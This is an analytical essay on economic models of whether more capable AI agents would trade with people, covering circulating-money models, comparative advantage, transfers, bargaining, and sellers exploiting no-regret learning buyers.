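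The two models also differ in what happens if the improvement continues. *Can Productivity Progress in China hurt the US?*, a reply to Samuelson, extends his example to three goods. It accepts that one country's progress can hurt another but finds the loss less permanent than he suggested, since continued progress is likely to benefit all the trading countries. Even in the two-good example, trade would resume if China improved further in good 1, because the two countries' relative costs would differ again, and China would now export good 1 and import good 2. In the circulating-money model, A's further progress at serving itself does not bring trade back, because it raises the amount B has to offer before A will trade again.

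### Who buys from whom

Ability alone doesn't determine who benefits in this model. In the paper's last example, Agent 1 gets 9.8 per dollar from Agent 2, 1 per dollar from Agent 3 and nothing from itself. Yet Agent 1 does best by spending all its money on Agent 3, because Agent 3 spends half its money on Agent 1, while Agent 2 spends only 1% of its money on Agent 1.

Agent 2 offers Agent 1 nearly ten times as much utility per dollar as Agent 3 does, but a dollar spent on Agent 2 takes about 36.1 periods to return on average, compared with 3.65 for Agent 3. Dividing utility by return time gives 0.271 for Agent 2 and 0.274 for Agent 3, so Agent 3 is the better choice by only about 1%. Agent 1 would spend everything on Agent 2 if Agent 2 offered 9.9 per dollar instead of 9.8, or spent 1.1% of its money on Agent 1 instead of 1%.

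The result is more robust when the suppliers are closer in quality. The spending pattern comes from the 2023 paper by Cai and colleagues, in which Agent 2 was only about 10% better value than Agent 3. As they raised the share of its money that Agent 2 spends on Agent 1 from zero to 30%, the gap between the best strategy and choosing the best-value supplier narrowed. With their numbers, the share would have to reach about 43% before Agent 2 became the better choice.

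Even agents of equal ability can end up with unequal shares. In Theorems 3 and 4, each of three agents offers 1 per dollar to the other two and nothing to itself. By Theorem 3, it is an equilibrium for each agent to divide its money equally between the other two. Each then holds a third of the money and gets a payoff of 1/3.

Buying in a circle is not an equilibrium (Theorem 4), although it gives the same payoffs at first. Suppose Agent 1 buys only from Agent 2, Agent 2 only from Agent 3, and Agent 3 only from Agent 1. Agent 1's money takes three periods to come back. If Agent 1 bought from Agent 3 instead, the money would come back in two periods, and Agent 1's payoff would rise to 1/2. Agent 2 would then have no customers and lose all its money, even though it is exactly as good a supplier as the others.

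The theorem does not cover what happens after this switch, but the resulting arrangement is itself an equilibrium. Agents 1 and 3 buy only from each other, each gets 1/2, and neither can gain by buying from Agent 2. Agent 2 gets nothing, no matter what it does with its money. An agent can therefore be useless to another, or be left with nothing, even when all the agents are equally capable.

Agents can also change the outcome by acting together. In Theorem 5, one agent trades with two others, who maximise their combined payoff, don't buy from each other and spend the same share of their money on buying from the first agent. These two behave like a single agent, so the partial-trade equilibrium of the two-agent model also applies here, with the first agent dividing its purchases equally between them.

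Suppose each of the three agents gets 1 unit of utility per dollar it spends on itself, and the first agent and each of its two partners get 3 units per dollar they spend on each other. In the equilibrium, the first agent spends a quarter of its money on each partner, and each partner spends half its money on the first agent. A dollar that a partner spends on the first agent buys 3 units of utility and takes three periods on average to return to either partner. The partners would get the same 3 units by spending the dollar on themselves in each of those periods, so they gain nothing from trading.

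If the partners acted separately, each would count only the money that came back to itself. The money would take seven periods on average to return, because some of it would go to the other partner first. Each partner would get only 3/7 per period from a dollar spent on the first agent, compared with 1 from its own products, so it would stop buying from the first agent. With the same abilities and prices, this trade is an equilibrium only when the partners pool their interests.

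## Which assumptions produce the zero?

Nobody appears to have published a criticism of *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai et al., March 2026). Its model makes strong assumptions about prices, money and time, and changing them one at a time shows which ones the result depends on. The calculations below, which are not in the paper, suggest that the result for two agents is much easier to overturn than the result for two AI systems and two people.

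### Fixed prices

In the model, each buyer gets a fixed amount of utility per dollar spent with each seller. This fixes prices too, since a lower price would give buyers more utility per dollar. In the earlier example of an agent that became more capable, A gets 2 per dollar from itself and 3 from B, while B gets 1 from itself and 100 from A. The only equilibrium is therefore no trade, with payoffs of 1 for A and 0.5 for B.

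If B cuts its price by 25%, a dollar buys a third more of B's products, so A gets 4 per dollar instead of 3. That is exactly twice what A gets from itself, and full trade becomes an equilibrium again. B's payoff rises from 0.5 to 50 and A's from 1 to 2. At 4 per dollar, A is indifferent between buying and not buying, so B might cut its price slightly further to give A a reason to buy.

This works even if B isn't good at anything, because if its products were worth a hundredth as much to A, it could charge a hundredth as much. So between two agents, the doubling condition prevents trade only if the seller can't lower its price. This can happen with people, who can't work for less than it costs them to live, and it matters for human wages under advanced AI, but the agents in this model have no living costs.

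A price cut also seems to help Carl and Dina, the two people in the four-agent example. The AI systems, Alpha and Beta, get 10 per dollar from each other and 3 from either person. If Carl and Dina cut their prices by slightly more than 70%, they would offer more than 10 per dollar. Alpha could then trade with Carl, and Beta with Dina. Each person would get 250 per period instead of 75, and each AI system would get slightly more than its current 250. But Carl and Dina would have to do more than three times as much work for the same money. They can do this because production costs nothing in the model, and their gain disappears if production has a cost.

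Prices usually change. In *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of his 1817 book on political economy, David Ricardo describes a merchant who makes unusually high profits from wine. These profits attract more capital to the wine trade until the price of wine falls and the extra profit is gone.

*Proportional Dynamics in Exchange Economies* (Brânzei, Devanur and Rabani, 2019) studies an economy in which money circulates and prices can change. Money also circulates in the model of Cai and co-authors, but prices there cannot change. Every day, each agent brings one unit of its own good to market and bids for the goods it wants. The bidders share each good in proportion to their bids, and the seller keeps the money to bid with the next day. The price of a good is the sum of the bids on it, so a good that attracts few bids is cheap. Agents then shift their bids towards the goods that brought them the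 most benefit.

Brânzei and colleagues prove that if every extra unit of a good is worth as much as the last, agents' benefits converge to those of a market equilibrium. In a market equilibrium, all goods sell and each agent has the best bundle it can afford. Prices may keep cycling if two groups buy only from each other, because they swap their money every day. But if every agent saves a fixed fraction of its money, prices also converge.

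If each of the original four numbers is the value of one unit of work, A and B swap units in the equilibrium of such a market. A gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get from its own unit, and B gets 100 instead of 1. A trades even though it gains only 50%, so the doubling condition no longer applies.

In the circulating-money model, an agent that collects all the money can produce twice as much for itself as an agent that holds half, so buying from someone else has to be at least twice as good. This condition disappears in the market because each agent has only one unit of its own work to offer, even if it holds all the money.

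A and B can trade even if A prefers its own work, as the AI systems in Theorem 6 do. Suppose a unit of B's work is worth only 1 to A, while a unit of A's own work is still worth 2. In the market equilibrium, A's unit costs twice as much as B's, so B trades its unit for half of A's, which is worth 50 to B. The half A keeps and the unit it receives are each worth 1 to A, for a total of 2. A would have the same without trade, so B gets the entire gain.

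But flexible prices don't get rid of the no-trade equilibrium. *Decentralized Trading Networks* (2026) considers markets in which agents make offers to buy and sell. If every buyer offers almost nothing and every seller asks a very high price, nobody can gain by changing only their own offers, so no trade is always an equilibrium. When a market has prices at which supply matches demand, it also has an equilibrium with trade, in which the gap between buying and selling offers can be as small as one likes. Theorem 1 of Cai and co-authors, that a no-trade equilibrium always exists, is therefore true of very ordinary markets, so we can learn little about AI from it.

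### Ricardo's argument for trade

John Stuart Mill's essay *Of the Laws of Interchange between Nations* credits Ricardo with being the first to properly explain why countries gain from trade. According to Mill, even the most philosophical writers before Ricardo thought countries benefited by having somewhere to sell surplus produce, or by recovering capital with a profit. The circulating-money model partly resembles this older view, because whether an agent should buy from another depends heavily on what it can sell in return.

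Ricardo's explanation was comparative advantage. In his example, which the Future of Freedom Foundation reproduces, a quantity of cloth takes the labour of 90 men in Portugal and 100 in England, and a quantity of wine takes 80 in Portugal and 120 in England. Portugal still imports cloth, because it gets more cloth for the same labour by making wine and selling it to England. If the countries swap this wine for this cloth, Portugal saves the labour of 10 men and England, the less productive country, saves the labour of 20.

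The argument also works when one side is far more productive. Suppose that in an hour a strong agent can make 100 units of software or 10 units of food, and a weak agent can make 1 unit of either. The strong agent gives up 10 units of software for each unit of food it makes, while the weak agent gives up only 1.

Any price between 1 and 10 units of software per unit of food leaves both agents better off. At a price of 5, the weak agent can spend an hour producing food and trade it for 5 units of software, instead of the 1 unit it could make itself in that hour. The strong agent makes those 5 units in three minutes, whereas producing the food itself would take six.

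A small trading partner can get most of the gain. Suppose the strong agent needs 100 units of food a day, and the weak agent can supply only 8. The strong agent must still make the other 92 itself, so each unit it buys saves it 10 units of software. If many strong agents compete to buy food, they will bid the price up to about 10 units of software, because at any lower price buying food is cheaper than making it. The weak agent then gets 80 units of software for a day's work, compared with 8 if it made software itself. A strong agent with no competitors could pay much less, so the outcome would depend on bargaining.

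In the circulating-money model, making one thing never stops an agent from making another, so this mechanism is absent. Each agent also has only one kind of product, though Cai and co-authors plan to consider different types of products.

### More than one product

Adding products can change the result even with fixed prices. No trade was the only equilibrium between A and B because A got 3 per dollar from B no matter how much it bought. But an agent with little use for most human work may still badly need a small amount of it.

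Suppose A gets 10 per dollar on the first 5% of its money that it spends on B, and 3 per dollar beyond that. If B spends everything on A, A does best by spending exactly 5% of its money on B. This gives A a payoff of about 2.29, compared with 2 if it buys nothing and keeps what B pays it. B gets about 4.76, more than nine times as much as with no trade, and has no reason to stop buying. A single useful product therefore creates an equilibrium with trade, even though A still makes almost everything for itself.

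The model also keeps skills fixed, although they can change over time. In another of their models, Yang and colleagues consider a low-skilled worker who can either do a task or hand it to AI. On a training task, using AI brings an immediate benefit of 15, compared with 10 for working alone. But the worker has a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled by doing the task alone, and no chance by handing it over. On novel problems, a highly skilled worker gets 100 by working alone and 1 by using AI.

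If a benefit one period away counts for 90% as much as the same benefit now (a discount factor of 0.9), the low-skilled worker does best by doing the training tasks alone and giving the repetitive ones to AI. The numbers, which Yang and colleagues chose for illustration, are not evidence about real workers. Still, people in the model have a reason, unrelated to where their money goes, to refuse AI for some tasks even though it remains useful to them for others.

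### When there is nothing to gain

In Ricardo's argument, both sides gain from trade because they give up different amounts of one good to make another. If the strong agent could make 100 units of either software or food in an hour, it would give up one unit of software for each unit of food, the same as the weak agent. No price would then make both better off, whether the strong agent was a hundred or a million times as productive.

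*Confusions About Comparative Advantage*, an Econlib article, says that comparative advantage exists only at the level of individuals, because only individuals weigh alternatives. If so, the gain from trade between people and AI is exactly zero only if every person faces the same trade-offs as the AI systems. That seems unlikely, given how much people's skills and circumstances vary. But the gain could be very small. If the strong agent could make either 100 units of software or 95 of food, it would trade at most 1.05 units of software for a unit of food, which the weak agent could supply for 1.

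Carl and Dina are in the position where nobody can gain. Everyone in their economy gets 10 from an AI system's work and 3 from a person's, leaving aside their own. Suppose again that these are the values of one unit of work, and that each agent has one unit to offer. An AI system would want at least 3⅓ units of human work for one unit of its own, because it can get 10 by trading with the other AI system. A person would give at most 3⅓ units, because they can get 3 per unit from the other person. Trade between the groups therefore can't make anyone better off. The 70% price cut helped Carl and Dina only because they could do any amount of extra work without giving anything up.

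A small difference in tastes or needs would create a gain. If Alpha and Beta got 3.5 from a unit of human work instead of 3, they would accept about 2.86 units of human work for one unit of their own. In a competitive market, Carl and Dina would then get 3.5 each instead of 3, and the AI systems would still get 10. The people would gain 17%, far less than B gained from its price cut.

In Yang and colleagues' example of two humans and one AI system, even flexible prices may not lead to trade with the AI. The AI values a unit of its own work at 1,000 and a unit of human work at 30, so it would want more than 33 units of human work for each unit of its own. At that price, H1 would get AI work worth about 3 for a unit of its own work. H1 would refuse, because it already gets 5 by trading with H2. H2 would lose even more by switching. If each agent has only a limited amount of work to offer, neither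 human benefits from the AI.

### Trading costs and the ants

Trade can also fail because arranging it takes too much time and money. Gulf News' *Ignoring transaction costs would be perilous* gives the example of a manager who wants a new feature for an app and uses the company's own programmers to avoid searching for outside ones. Some companies that had outsourced a lot of work later brought part of it back, even though the internet had made suppliers easier to find.

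In the software and food example, the two agents can gain at most 9 units of software from trading a unit of food, and the strong agent can make that much software in 5.4 minutes. If the strong agent needs longer than that to explain what it wants and check the delivery, trade isn't worthwhile.

Suppose the strong agent becomes ten times as productive at both goods. It still gives up 10 units of software to make the food, so the possible gain is still 9 units, but it can now make those 9 units in about 32 seconds. If dealing with the weak agent takes a minute, trade was worthwhile before the improvement but no longer is. Greater ability can therefore end trade without any of the model's assumptions about money, provided those dealings don't also get faster.

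*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that ants could do useful things for humans, such as cleaning pipes, driving other insects out of fields, looking for leaks inside walls, or leaving our houses when asked. It disagrees with an argument often made by people who doubt that advanced AI would trade with humans. They say that "we don't trade with ants", usually meaning that humans are so much more powerful than ants that ants have nothing to offer them.

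Grace's rough estimates suggest that ants could do work worth paying for, such as cleaning a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar, and she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. She guesses that the cafeteria floor collects less than 50 grams of crumbs, and meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a carcass. People charge about $35 an hour for light cleaning.

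Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Nobody can explain a job to an ant colony or offer it payment, and ants may not have the memory to keep an agreement. AI systems can talk to us, so a lack of communication wouldn't prevent trade with them.

But Grace accepts that the comparison with ants also makes humans' prospects look too good in one way. Ants can do many things that we can't, whereas AI systems may eventually be able to do everything that people do. She thinks people might still have some niche uses for a while after AI becomes very powerful. Some readers of her essay objected that an AI with overwhelming force could make people work for the bare minimum, or replace them with something better suited to the job, in which case being useful would give people little protection.

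Communication may also matter less than Grace suggests. *Biological market theory and comparative advantage* describes how, in 1998, Schwartz and Hoeksema applied Ricardo's principle to trade between species. Each species specialises in what it can produce at the lower relative cost and exchanges the surplus. Grace herself mentions ants that protect aphids from predators and feed on their honeydew. Both benefit, though they can't discuss terms. People and ants may instead lack a reliable link between work and payment, and language is just one way to create it.

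How much communicating with people would burden an AI system depends on whose time it takes. A system that can easily run many copies might assign one to deal with people, and a minute's delay would hardly matter. If computing power were scarce, the same delay could matter much more. Thompson makes a similar point about theft, arguing that a superintelligence would ignore people living at subsistence because the energy, compute and attention needed to rob them would be better used elsewhere.

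### Why money matters so much

In the circulating-money model, agents need money even to work for themselves. Yang and colleagues state this in their example, where an agent without wealth can neither buy services nor do its own jobs. Under this assumption, a farmer who ran out of cash could not dig her own garden.

Conversely, an agent that hoards money can produce more for itself. If A gets 2 per dollar from its own work, then with the same skills and working hours it gets 1 per period with half the money and 2 with all of it. A therefore has an incentive to take B's money without buying anything in return.

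The assumption that an agent needs money to work for itself is more plausible for a town than for a farmer, because people in a town use money to pay each other. But even a town that ran out of dollars could keep working by using IOUs.

If agents could work for themselves without money, the result for two agents would change. A could use B's dollars only to buy from B, so it would lose nothing by spending them. If selling took no effort, full trade would be an equilibrium whenever each agent got any benefit from the other's products. If selling took time that an agent could have spent working for itself, each agent would need to get more from the trade than from its own work, but not twice as much.

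The four-agent result is more robust to this change. Alpha and Beta could still spend money on each other, at 10 per dollar, so they would have no reason to buy from Carl or Dina at 3. A person who bought from the AI systems would still eventually run out of money and lose the benefits of trading with the other person, although they could live off their own work.

Carl and Dina could get around this by paying with vouchers redeemable only for their own work. Alpha could use the vouchers to buy from Beta, but somebody would eventually have to redeem them with Carl or Dina. Each voucher would be worth 3 to Alpha, and the products it sold in return would cost it nothing to make, so it would gain by accepting. The zero for Carl and Dina therefore depends partly on their using the same money as the AI systems.

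Vouchers would work less well if production took time and computing power that Alpha could use for something else. Comparative advantage would then matter again, and with Carl and Dina's numbers there would be nothing to gain. Because production uses no resources in the model, an AI system could give people everything they wanted and lose nothing, so scarcity can't explain why the humans get zero. Real AI systems need chips, electricity and land, so they would give something up by sharing their output, and they can end up competing with people for those resources.

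### How patient people have to be

The model's payoffs are averages over an infinite future, so a benefit that lasts for a limited time, however long, adds nothing to an agent's payoff. Cai and co-authors leave discounted utility to future work, and the follow-up by Yang and colleagues uses it.

Consider an agent B whom nobody buys from. It can spend a dollar on itself in every period and get d each time, or spend it once on a stronger agent and get c. If B's discount factor is D, spending the dollar on itself forever is worth

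d + dD + dD² + … = d/(1 − D)

so B should buy from the stronger agent if c/d is greater than 1/(1 − D).

| Discount factor D | How many times better than B's own products the stronger agent's must be |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

In the example where B gets 100 per dollar from A and 1 from itself, B would buy from A if its discount factor were 0.95, because it would get 100 now instead of a stream of benefits worth 20. B would then have no money, and in this model it couldn't work for itself either, but by its own standards it would have made the right choice.

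These thresholds also depend on how long a period is, which the model doesn't specify. Suppose B discounts the future by 5% a year. If money changes hands once a year, the stronger agent's products must be more than 20 times as good as B's own. If it changes hands once a month, they must be about 234 times as good, and if once a day, about 7,100 times. The model's case against buying from a much more capable AI is therefore strongest in an economy where money moves quickly, because a dollar spent outside the community would otherwise soon have been spent many times within it.

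Discounting makes much less difference to the doubling condition. If two agents spend everything on each other, each dollar comes back after two periods, and trade is worthwhile if the other agent's products are at least 1 + D times as good as one's own, where D is the discount factor. When D is 0.95, the threshold is 1.95 instead of 2, so an AI system deciding whether to buy from a person would behave almost as it does in the original model.

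People's impatience leads them to buy from AI in the previous model, but in Thompson's model a superintelligence's impatience can stop it from buying from people, because it has to pay them in advance and wait for the goods. It trades only if its discount factor is at least the payoff from ignoring people divided by the payoff from trading with them. If trade is worth 5% more than ignoring them, the discount factor must be at least about 0.952. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

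### Spending that depends on what others do

Because spending shares are fixed, an agent in the model can't make its purchases from another agent depend on whether that agent buys from it. Yang and colleagues let spending vary over time and with an agent's wealth, but leave strategies that depend on past behaviour for future work.

In the earlier comparison with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, refusing to buy from a cheater was not enough to sustain trade, because the cheater could keep the extra dollar. This conclusion assumes that extra money makes an agent's own work more productive. If it doesn't, the extra dollar is worth little to a cheater that has lost its only supplier, and the threat to stop buying can sustain trade.

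A binding contract would let both agents gain even under the original assumptions. Suppose A and B each get 1 per dollar spent with themselves and 1.5 per dollar spent with the other, and each starts with half the money. Without a contract, each gets 0.5. With one, an intermediary could hold both payments and release them only when both agents had paid. Neither could then take the other's money and refuse to spend its own, so each would get 0.75.

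Carl and Dina could use the same kind of contract with the AI systems. The earlier arrangement, in which each group sent the other $10, would have benefited everyone, but the AI systems could accept the people's $10 and send nothing back. A contract that made each payment conditional on the other would prevent this. Both groups would still have to sign it, and not trading would remain an equilibrium if each expected the other to refuse.

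### Income that doesn't come from sales

In the model, people receive money only when someone buys from them. In reality, they also receive pensions, benefits, interest, rent and dividends. These payments could give people back money they spend on AI, even if AI systems never hired anyone.

A small transfer changes the outcome for A and B. At the original prices, A gets 3 per dollar from B and won't buy. If a tax moves 2% of A's money to B in every period, B's best choice is to spend everything it has on A, which gives it a payoff of about 1.96. If B spent the money on itself instead, it would eventually hold all the money, but its payoff would be only 1.

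A's payoff is about 1.92, compared with 1 when each agent kept half the money and neither traded. A gains because B immediately spends the transfer on A's products, leaving A with about 98% of the money. If A had started with almost all the money, it would lose slightly from the tax. In both cases, B buys from A regardless of what else A does, so the equilibrium in which B buys nothing no longer exists.

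The transfer has to exceed d/(c − d), the same expression that gave A's spending share in the partial-trade equilibrium. With B's numbers, this is 1/99, or about 1% of A's money per period. If A improved so that B got 1,000 per dollar from A's products instead of 100, a transfer of about 0.1% would be enough. The more useful A's products are to B, the less income B needs before they are worth buying.

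Dividends would have the same effect as the tax. If B owned a share of A that paid out 2% of A's money each period, B would again buy from A, even though A never bought from B. The zero in the two-agent model therefore depends on the assumption that people have no claim on the AI's income, so it matters who owns the AI.

Cai and co-authors also want to study growth in the money supply, whether through central-bank policy or higher productivity. If the new money went to B and prices rose in line with the money supply, it would work like the transfer from A. But if each agent's holdings grew by the same percentage, their shares would stay the same and they would have the same reasons not to trade.

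### Where the money starts

One assumption in the model's mathematics also fails in its main results. Cai and co-authors assume, as in 2023, that the network is connected, so the starting amounts make no difference in the long run. But the network isn't connected in a no-trade equilibrium, so the starting amounts do matter there.

The theorems still hold, because agents can compare their long-run payoffs if we know how much money each had at the start, and they have the same reasons not to buy. But this means the model can't explain how well off people would be. Carl and Dina get 75 each because they start with $50 of the $100 between them. If they started with $10 between them, they would get 15 each in the same equilibrium, and the AI systems would have the other $90.

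Even tiny purchases between the groups would reconnect the network, and the starting amounts would not matter in the long run. Suppose that, out of habit or by mistake, the people spend 1% of their money on the AI systems in every period, and the AI systems spend 0.1% of theirs on the people. The people would end up with about 9% of all the money, whether they started with $10 or $90. If each group spent 0.1% of its money on the other, the people would end up with half.

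## Can a stronger agent trade with a weaker one and keep all the gain?

Flexible prices, binding contracts and outside income can all bring back trade that the circulating-money model rules out, but they don't guarantee that the weaker side gains much. The firm that offered Ana $10.01 a day traded with her and still kept almost all of the $20 they created together. How two agents split the gains depends mostly on who sets the terms and what the other side could do instead.

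### A single offer

Suppose a buyer values a service at $10 and the seller can provide it for $2, so the gains from trade are $8. The seller knows both numbers and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer of $9.99. The buyer accepts because gaining a cent is better than gaining nothing, and the seller keeps $7.99.

The seller gets this much because it makes the only offer, not because it is more capable. If the buyer made the only offer, it would offer $2.01 and keep $7.99. To get this much, the seller also needs the buyer to believe that it would walk away if refused. The $9.99 offer is take-it-or-leave-it only if the seller would refuse a counteroffer of $6, even though accepting would earn it $4 and refusing would earn it nothing.

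An outside option limits what the seller can charge. If the job is worth $10 to the buyer and the buyer could do it itself for $6, it would gain $4 without trading, so the seller can't charge more than $5.99. At that price, the buyer gains $4.01, only one cent more than it would without the trade.

A rival seller can do more for the buyer. If a rival can provide the same service for $3, the first seller has to charge $2.99 to be sure of the sale, and the buyer keeps $7.01. If both sellers' costs are $2, competition pushes the price down to $2 and the buyer gets the whole $8 gain.

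The buyer can also benefit if the seller doesn't know how much the service is worth to the buyer. Suppose the service costs the seller $2 to provide, and the seller thinks the buyer is equally likely to value it at $10 or $7. Charging $10 earns the seller $4 on average, because half of all buyers refuse, while charging $7 earns it $5. So it charges $7, and a buyer who values the service at $10 keeps $3. But the seller's ignorance can also prevent trade. If the lower value were $4, the seller would do better to charge $10, and buyers with the lower value would go without, even though a price of $3 would benefit both sides. A more capable seller might be better at guessing what each buyer would pay, which would avoid these lost sales but also let it take the $3 that the buyer keeps in the first example.

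### A buyer that learns from experience

Buyers who make the same purchase many times can learn which offers are good. Braverman, Mao and colleagues proved in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) that a seller who understands how a buyer learns can sometimes exploit that learning to keep nearly all the gain from trade.

Their buyer is a "no-regret" learner. Regret is the difference between what a learner earned and what it would have earned by choosing the best single option every time. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other side does. One standard method, exponential weights, chooses options at random but favours those with better past results. With two options and 10,000 rounds, the bound on its average regret in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) works out at less than 2% of the largest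 possible payoff per round.

Real buyers may behave similarly. Braverman and colleagues cite research by Nekipelov and co-authors, who found that advertisers' bids on Bing were largely consistent with no-regret learning. Zhao (2026) writes in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* that automated bidding agents also increasingly use techniques from this field.

Many common no-regret methods, including exponential weights, are also "mean-based", meaning they nearly always pick the option that has done best on average so far. More precisely, in a game with T rounds, if one option's total payoff so far trails another's by more than γT, a mean-based learner picks the trailing option with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows.

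An example from Braverman and colleagues, converted here to dollars and 600 rounds, shows the weakness of this rule. In every round, a seller offers an item that costs it nothing to supply. The item is worth $1 to the buyer in half of the rounds, $2 in a quarter and $4 in a quarter, and only the buyer knows which. If the buyer gets the item every time, the items are worth $1,200 to it in total. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most $600, which it gets by charging any of $1, $2 or $4.

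Now suppose the seller gives the item away for the first 300 rounds and charges $4 for the last 300. The buyer keeps a separate record of its results for each of the three values.

When the item is worth $4, the buyer always buys it, because the price never exceeds $4. When it is worth $2, the buyer gains $2 each time in the first half and loses $2 each time in the second. Its total gain from buying stays above zero until the very end, so until then buying looks better than not buying. When the item is worth $1, the buyer loses $3 each time in the second half. By round 400 these losses have cancelled its earlier gains, and it stops buying.

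The seller therefore earns $400 in rounds 301 to 400, when the buyer always buys, and another $400 in rounds 401 to 600, when the buyer buys half the time. Its total is $800, a third more than the most it could earn from a fixed price.

By offering more options, each of them good at first and bad later, the seller can get almost everything. Theorem 3.1 says that for any ε greater than zero, there is a strategy against a mean-based buyer that earns the seller at least

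(1 − ε) × Val × T − o(T)

Here Val is the item's average value to the buyer, and o(T) becomes negligible compared with T as the number of rounds grows. In the example, the seller's revenue would approach $2 a round, which is all the value available.

The seller can fix this schedule before the first round, and the same schedule works for any distribution of the buyer's values. The buyer therefore can't protect itself by keeping its values secret, though secrecy helped when there was only one offer.

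Braverman and colleagues argue that continuing to pay $4 for something worth $2 is obviously foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan. The buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary, and its long record of good results is a reason to keep buying.

The scheme also requires a buyer who will bid more than the item is worth, since each option is a bid and the seller can't charge more than the bid. A buyer who never overbids loses less, but the seller can still earn more than it would from a fixed price. Suppose the buyer pays what it bids, and the seller requires at least $2 for the first 200 rounds and at least $1 after that. When the item is worth $4, the buyer keeps bidding $2 until the end, although $1 would be enough after round 200, because bidding $2 would have earned it more over all the rounds so far.

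| Seller's scheme over 600 rounds | Seller earns | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $1 | $600 | $600 |
| Fixed price of $2 | $600 | $300 |
| Fixed price of $4 | $600 | $0 |
| Minimum bid falls from $2 to $1, and the buyer never bids above its value | $700 | $400 |
| Free for 300 rounds, then $4 | $800 | $300 |
| Scheme in Theorem 3.1, over many rounds | Close to all the value | Close to nothing |

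Both sides do better with the falling minimum bid than with a fixed price of $2, because the buyer gets the item more often. So the seller's extra revenue doesn't always come at the buyer's expense. Braverman and colleagues left open whether a buyer could benefit from being exploitable when the seller uses its best scheme.

### More buyers, or another seller

Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) proved in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* that a seller can also take nearly all the value from any number of mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. (This is Linda Cai, not the Cai of the circulating-money papers.) This is harder than selling to one buyer, because the seller has to find out who values the item most in each round and still charge that buyer the full value.

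Their auction runs in phases. In the first half of each phase, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so each buyer builds up a good record with the bid that matches its value. In the second half, the seller adds large surcharges, and the winners pay them because of that record. The auction shows what is possible in principle, over a very long series of sales. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues call it "fairly impractical" and don't intend it as a guide for real sellers.

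A seller can leave a no-regret buyer with no gain, but can't cause it a large average loss. The buyer can always bid zero, so on average it can't do much worse than if it had never taken part.

A second seller raises this minimum. Suppose the buyer in the 600-round example can always buy the same item elsewhere for $1. Doing so every round would gain it $600, so a no-regret learner that counts this among its options will end up with about $600 or more, whatever the first seller does. The buyer can use the same simple learning rule as before, but it now compares the first seller's offers with buying elsewhere instead of with going without.

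The same weakness can affect people who sell their work. Zhao notes that researchers have found similar manipulation in principal–agent problems, where one party pays another to act for it. For example, an employer might pay generously for hard work until the worker's record favours working hard, and then pay less.

### Learning rules that protect the buyer

Some learning rules prevent this. Braverman and colleagues designed one in which the buyer compares its results with how it would have done by acting as if the item were worth less to it. In the example, the buyer who values the item at $2 would then find it better to act as it does when the item is worth only $1, and so stop buying at round 400. Theorem 3.2 shows that no strategy earns the seller more from a buyer using this rule than the best fixed price would, apart from an amount that becomes negligible over many rounds.

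The protection extends to games other than buying and selling. A learner has no swap regret if it couldn't have done better by replacing one of its options with another every time it chose that option. A strategic opponent's Stackelberg payoff is what it would get by committing to one strategy and letting the other side respond as well as possible. Hartline contrasts ordinary no-regret learners, against which the opponent can sometimes earn more than this payoff, with learners that have no swap regret, against which it can't. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) explains that the opponent does best against a learner with no swap regret by using the same Stackelberg strategy in every round.

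A buyer can get this protection using standard methods. Hartline describes a way to convert any ordinary no-regret method into one with no swap regret. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) shows that a form of gradient ascent, which adjusts bids in small steps towards higher payoffs, limits the seller to about what it would earn from the best fixed price.

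Zhao then proved that any no-regret method, even exponential weights, can protect bidders in single-item auctions if they change what they learn about. Each bidder must update one plan that covers all its possible values and never bids less for a higher one, rather than keep a separate record for each value. If every bidder does this, the seller's average revenue can exceed that of the best auction for truthful bidders only by an amount that shrinks to zero. This holds even if the seller changes the auction format every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing.

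Outside auctions, exploiting a learner can be difficult even when the learner has no special protection. Zhao cites a proof that finding a nearly optimal way to manipulate exponential weights is NP-hard in general games, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), finding the best commitment against some mean-based learners can take an exponential number of interactions. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that an opponent who doesn't know the learner's payoffs can't guarantee even its Stackelberg payoff against every no-regret learner. But these results do little to protect the buyer in Theorem 3.1, because that seller doesn't need to do such a search or know the buyer's values.

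Another limit of the protective rules matters more for weaker agents: the rules hold the seller to what it could earn from the best fixed price, which can still be the whole gain from the trade. If the service is always worth $10 to the buyer and the seller knows it, the best fixed price is just under $10. A careful learner then gains a cent, the same as the buyer who faced a single offer. Better learning lets buyers keep the benefit of their private information, but it doesn't give them bargaining power.

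### When being limited is an advantage

A weaker agent can sometimes get more than half of the gains because it is weaker. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak*, studied a repeated game between a fully rational player and one limited to the strategies of a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. They showed that the rational player has a strategy that is best against any such machine, and that the limited player can sometimes exploit this to "blackmail" its opponent.

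The following machine, which is not from their paper, shows how this can happen. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. As long as its opponent cooperates, the machine alternates between cooperating and defecting. If the opponent ever defects, the machine defects until the opponent has cooperated twice in a row, and then starts again by cooperating.

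The opponent averages 1.5 per round if it always cooperates and 1 if it always defects. Defecting once for a payoff of 4 and then accepting two rounds of punishment gives it an average of only 1.33. A rational opponent therefore cooperates every time, and the machine averages 3.5, more than the 3 it would get if both cooperated. The opponent can't get better terms by making threats, because the machine can't change its behaviour.

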